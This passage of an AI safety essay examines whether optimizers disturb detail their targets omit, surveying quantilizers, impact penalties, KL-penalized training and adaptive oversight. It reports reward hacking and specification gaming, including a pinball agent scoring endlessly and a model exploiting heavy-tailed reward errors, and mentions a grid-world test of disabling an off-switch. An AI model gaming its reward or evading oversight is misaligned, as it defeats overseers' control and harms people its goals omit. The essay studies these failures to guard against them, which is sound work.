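More recent work questions how much the similarity scores mean. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues challenge the evidence for convergence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) interprets their argument to mean that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations, which can arise more easily as the space of possible correlations grows. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On a standard measure of similarity, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612, so training had made the models less alike by this measure. A high score may therefore reflect a shared design more than a shared representation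 of the world, and it is poor evidence that either model has discarded any information.

### Loss in the model and loss in the target

A network's world model may never have contained a detail, or it may contain the detail while a smaller representation, built from what several sources share, omits it. If a designer uses the smaller representation as an optimizer's target, preserving the detail does not improve the optimizer's score, even if the world model describes the detail perfectly.

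Shihata (2026), in *Asymmetric Multimodal Learning*, provides the clearest example. The study starts with features from frozen networks, which further training can't change, and trains small networks on top of them to produce codes for two media. Some of these codes only had to match each other. Others had one part that had to match and another part reserved for private information. Shihata tested them on artificial data with known shared and private factors:

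| Factor | Frozen features | Codes that only had to match | Codes with a private part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both media | 84.6% | 81.1% | 79.4% |
| Private to the images | 79.5% | 55.3% | 74.9% |
| Private to the text | 77.3% | 51.9% | 73.8% |
| Requires both media | 85.9% | 48.3% | 84.2% |

The matching codes kept nearly all the shared information but lost most of the useful information that wasn't shared. The frozen features were the same throughout, so they still contained everything missing from the codes.

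Shihata also tested questions about computer-generated scenes, such as how many blue cubes are behind a cylinder. A classifier that used the frozen features answered 45.6% correctly. Accuracy fell to 21.3% with the matching codes and rose to 39.6% with the private parts, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. But Shihata points out that the codes for scenes and questions never came to match, because a question has so little in common with its scene. The scene results therefore show what can happen when somebody chooses the wrong training objective, and only the artificial data test the theory about shared information. The study is also small, with two training runs on the artificial data and three on the scenes.

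If the detail is missing only from the target, a designer can recover it from the world model. If it is missing from the world model too, further processing can't restore it, as Shihata proves for anything that combines the two codes, and someone has to make new observations. The masked autoencoder and the work on memorization suggest that models trained to predict their data keep a lot of private detail, so for such models, loss in the target is the greater worry. Making the model larger or more accurate won't help if the designer still builds the target from shared features.

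A designer who wants to recover a lost detail must also know which one to look for. Wang and colleagues' reconstruction method avoids this requirement by keeping more detail of every kind. But when they gave reconstruction too much weight, accuracy began to fall, probably because the representation was keeping noise along with useful detail.

None of these studies includes an optimizer that could change the detail its target omits. The researchers only measure how well a classifier can answer questions about fixed photographs, jokes and patient records. If an optimizer had to produce images whose contrastive representations matched those of Dufumier and colleagues' originals, it could probably use whichever of the ten textures was easiest to produce, since the representation hardly distinguishes them. But it might respond to faint traces of texture that a linear classifier can't detect, and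 then it would tend to keep the original. It might also find images that match the representation without showing any recognizable shape, in which case the problem would be faulty measurement rather than omitted detail. The classifier's score of 11.6% isn't enough to determine which of these would happen.

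## Whether an optimizer can leave unmeasured detail undisturbed

A target that omits a detail does harm only if pursuing the target changes the detail, which is premise 3 of the objection. Whether that happens depends on how the optimizer meets its target, which a designer can partly control.

### When everything else stays ordinary

In the most favourable case, the optimizer sets the latent and everything else turns out as it usually does at that setting. If V(x) is the value of a world x, the expected value is then

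E[V | Λ = λ] = Σ P(x | Λ = λ) V(x),

which is the average value of the worlds that ordinarily have this latent. Take the 1,000 people whose appearance matches their feelings 99% of the time. If an optimizer got all of them to look happy by the means that usually make people look happy, about 990 would be happy, although the optimizer never measured a feeling.

This average doesn't show whether any particular thing survives, such as the original purple lines on the artist's first picture. A new set of purple lines would be ordinary for a picture of this kind, but the lines on this picture don't ordinarily change overnight, so a lot depends on which sense of "ordinary" is meant. An optimizer that kept to what usually happens to this picture would leave most of its lines alone.

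The favourable case also fails because a search for the highest score tends to find unusual means. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model with three possible outputs. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each, and their true quality is 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a quality of 0.4. The reward mixes quality with an irrelevant feature that the third output has in abundance, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, but a maximizer always picks the third. Here the reward counts something irrelevant, but the arithmetic would be the same if the third output scored well by sacrificing something the target omits.

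### Choosing at random among good ordinary actions

In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed a kind of agent called a quantilizer, which searches only within ordinary behaviour. The designer supplies a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. The quantilizer ranks them by their score on the target and picks at random from the top fraction q. In other words, it behaves ordinarily, given that the score is high, which makes it a practical version of the favourable case. With the three outputs above, it does as follows:

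| How the output is chosen | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Top half (q = 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Top tenth (q = 0.1) | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Top fiftieth (q = 0.02), same as maximizing | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The guarantee takes one line to prove. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is. So if D(a) is the ordinary probability of action a, and c(a) ≥ 0 is the harm it does,

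expected harm ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (ordinary expected harm)/q.

If one restorer in 10,000 would repaint the purple lines, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 repaints them at most one time in 100. This limit holds even if nobody specifies the purple lines, which is why the method suits discarded detail well. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the institute where Taylor worked, adds that quantilizing is the best of the strategies that limit harm in this way.

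The bound is only useful if ordinary behaviour seldom does the harm. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that teachers may forget to mention some failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This argument is reasonable for repainting a picture, but less so for pain that a patient can't report. If clinicians who believe that vegetative patients feel nothing withhold pain relief half the time, the bound on the probability of harm for q = 0.01 is 50, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

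MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A harm that takes three unusual steps, each with an independent chance of one in 1,000, ordinarily happens one time in a billion. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01 can make every step 100 times as likely, which raises the chance of the harm to one in 1,000. If it quantilizes the whole plan instead, the chance is at most one in ten million. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but assumes that the costs are independent.

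*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much good the omitted part of value can do. Without that limit, ordinary actions may look harmless on average only because great benefits cancel out great harms, and the quantilizer may select the harmful actions.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor targets. In one, the target rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so an ordinary optimizer leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. Quantilizers got better true results than the optimizers on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theory offered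 a guarantee only for pinball, so it was a poor guide to where quantilizing would help most.

The factor of 1/q limits benefits as well as harms. If one ordinary action in a billion would lead to a cure for a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most one time in ten million. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers expect a "significant performance cost" and doubt that the method will be worth it. Marklund and colleagues are more hopeful about limits on capability in general. They prove that under their conditions, the right limit averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, although a designer still has to find it.

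### Preserving the ability to do other things

Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use this fact to discourage side effects that nobody has listed. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals in addition to its main one. For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(a) be the most discounted reward the agent could get by pursuing that goal after action a, and Qᵢ(∅) the most it could get after doing nothing for a step. The penalty is

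penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)|.

The penalty is divided by the sum of the Qᵢ(∅) and multiplied by λ, and the agent maximizes its main reward minus the result. It therefore avoids both losing and gaining the ability to do other things.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. The dangers included pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling an off-switch. An ordinary agent failed three of the tests, while an agent with the penalty and a model for planning ahead passed all five. The auxiliary goals were random, and five were enough in the crate world. This is encouraging, but unlike the quantilizer, the method has no bound on harm. The theorems establish only that learning converges.

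The penalty would reflect the loss of a memory if the loss were permanent and some auxiliary goal depended on the memory. At the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the memory exists is worth 250 in total, and permanently erasing the memory loses all of that. But an agent that can restore the memory a step later loses only 1, so the penalty for disturbing things shrinks as the agent becomes able to restore more of them.

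Hidden pain is even harder to register. After a patient has been in pain for a minute, the agent may still be able to do everything it could do before, so a penalty on lost abilities can be close to zero. If the auxiliary goals depend only on what a camera and microphone pick up, two actions that look and sound alike receive the same penalty even when one hurts the patient. The grid worlds avoided this problem because each auxiliary goal gave a random reward to every possible state, so no detail was missing, but nobody can list every possible state of a hospital ward and assign rewards to them all.

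Choosing a very wide range of goals may not help much either. In his AXRP interview, Wentworth argues that most goals concern distant things, so averaging over many of them picks out natural abstractions. If so, the penalty mostly protects what the latent already contains. Even if the penalty included one equally attainable auxiliary goal for each of 1,000 people, ruining one person's goal would add only 0.001 to the scaled penalty. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent would ruin that goal for any gain above 0.00067.

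When λ was above 1, however, Turner and colleagues' agent never completed its task, because doing so would have ended the episode and left it unable to do anything else. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, reports that the method scales to complex environments. Wentworth expects the method to more or less work but thinks a low-impact machine can't do much of interest. If people asked it for an exotic material that took vast amounts of energy to make, it would make as little as possible and then try to stop them from building new industries with the material.

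Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty for language models. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be weaker models, and measure how far an action's scores differ from those of a safe default. The weight λ changes after every step:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the harm observed, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate and η is the step size. They prove that the average observed harm eventually falls to α or below in any sequence of situations. The proof assumes that the default is harmless and that the overseers' scores distinguish it from every other action.

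One test used a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of games in which players face moral trade-offs. Five overseers each looked for a different kind of wrongdoing:

| Setting | Rate of avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Tolerate 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Tolerate 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Tolerate 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always take the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

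A loose limit did not reduce the reward, while the strictest of the three reduced it by more than a quarter. But the method responds only to observed harm. At the 5% setting, each step without an observed violation lowered λ by 0.005. A hundred steps of unnoticed harm would therefore lower it by 0.5, a large drop given that its peak in these runs averaged about 0.8. The agent would become less cautious while the harm continued. Overman and Bayati add that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate.

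### Penalizing departures from ordinary behaviour

Developers often train language models on a reward fitted to people's judgements, with a penalty for departing from how the model behaved beforehand. The model maximizes

E[U] − β × KL,

where U is the reward, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old, and β sets the size of the penalty. One might hope that whatever the reward omits would then stay roughly as it was.

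*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose ordinary behaviour has a 1/t² chance of scoring above t, so a score above a million has a chance of one in a trillion. A model could deliberately get such a score one time in 100,000 and otherwise behave as before. This would raise its average score by at least 10, but the divergence from its earlier behaviour would be only about 0.0002 bits, so a penalty of any normal size would hardly matter. In this way, the reward can grow without limit while the true value stays no higher than before training.

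A model that behaves as before 99,999 times in 100,000 disturbs very little discarded detail. But in the remaining case it takes an action that it has made ten million times as likely, and if that action destroys something irreplaceable on a vast scale, the expected harm can be enormous. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can't make any action more than 100 times as likely. However, it still selects for high scores, and Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for conditioning on a high score. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough and independent of true value, the average true value of the top-scoring actions falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises.

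If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty increases true value indefinitely. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems not to hold in practice. It fails when an omitted detail competes with the target for resources, as purple ink does with green ink. But if true value is light-tailed, keeping the penalty strict limits the divergence and therefore how much the model can improve true value.

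They also examined two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed, though one of the plots was ambiguous. When they searched for inputs that one of the models scored too highly, using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02 while adding about 19 bits of divergence. A penalty on divergence would easily outweigh that gain. But the models had only 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the reward models developers use now.

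### Asking the people affected

These methods try to protect detail without knowing which detail matters, but people can often say which does. The owner can mention the purple lines, and most patients can say when something hurts. A designer could count each complaint as observed harm in Overman and Bayati's method, even if it arrives late. A delay of up to 50 steps raises the bound on average harm after 1,000 steps by less than five percentage points, and the increase keeps shrinking as the run continues.

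People leave a lot unsaid, though. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth points out that someone who asks an AI how to make a material also wants the AI not to turn the entire Earth into solar panels for the energy, but probably wouldn't think to say so. He considers the list of such conditions endless. A complaint can add a condition nobody thought of, but only after the damage is done, which is too late for an irreplaceable object.

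Some losses also prevent people from complaining about them. The woman who imagined playing tennis had no ordinary way to say that she was in pain. A person who has lost a memory may not know that anything is missing, and a friend's exact duplicate would report that all is well. In each case the designer receives no complaint, so a method that relaxes when nobody complains will do so despite the loss.

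People can avoid part of this problem by making requests in advance. They can ask for pain relief in case they become unresponsive, and a machine can provide it without detecting any pain. They can also ask the machine never to replace their friends with duplicates, even perfect ones. But they can only make such requests about losses they can imagine, and a powerful optimizer may meet its target in ways nobody has imagined.
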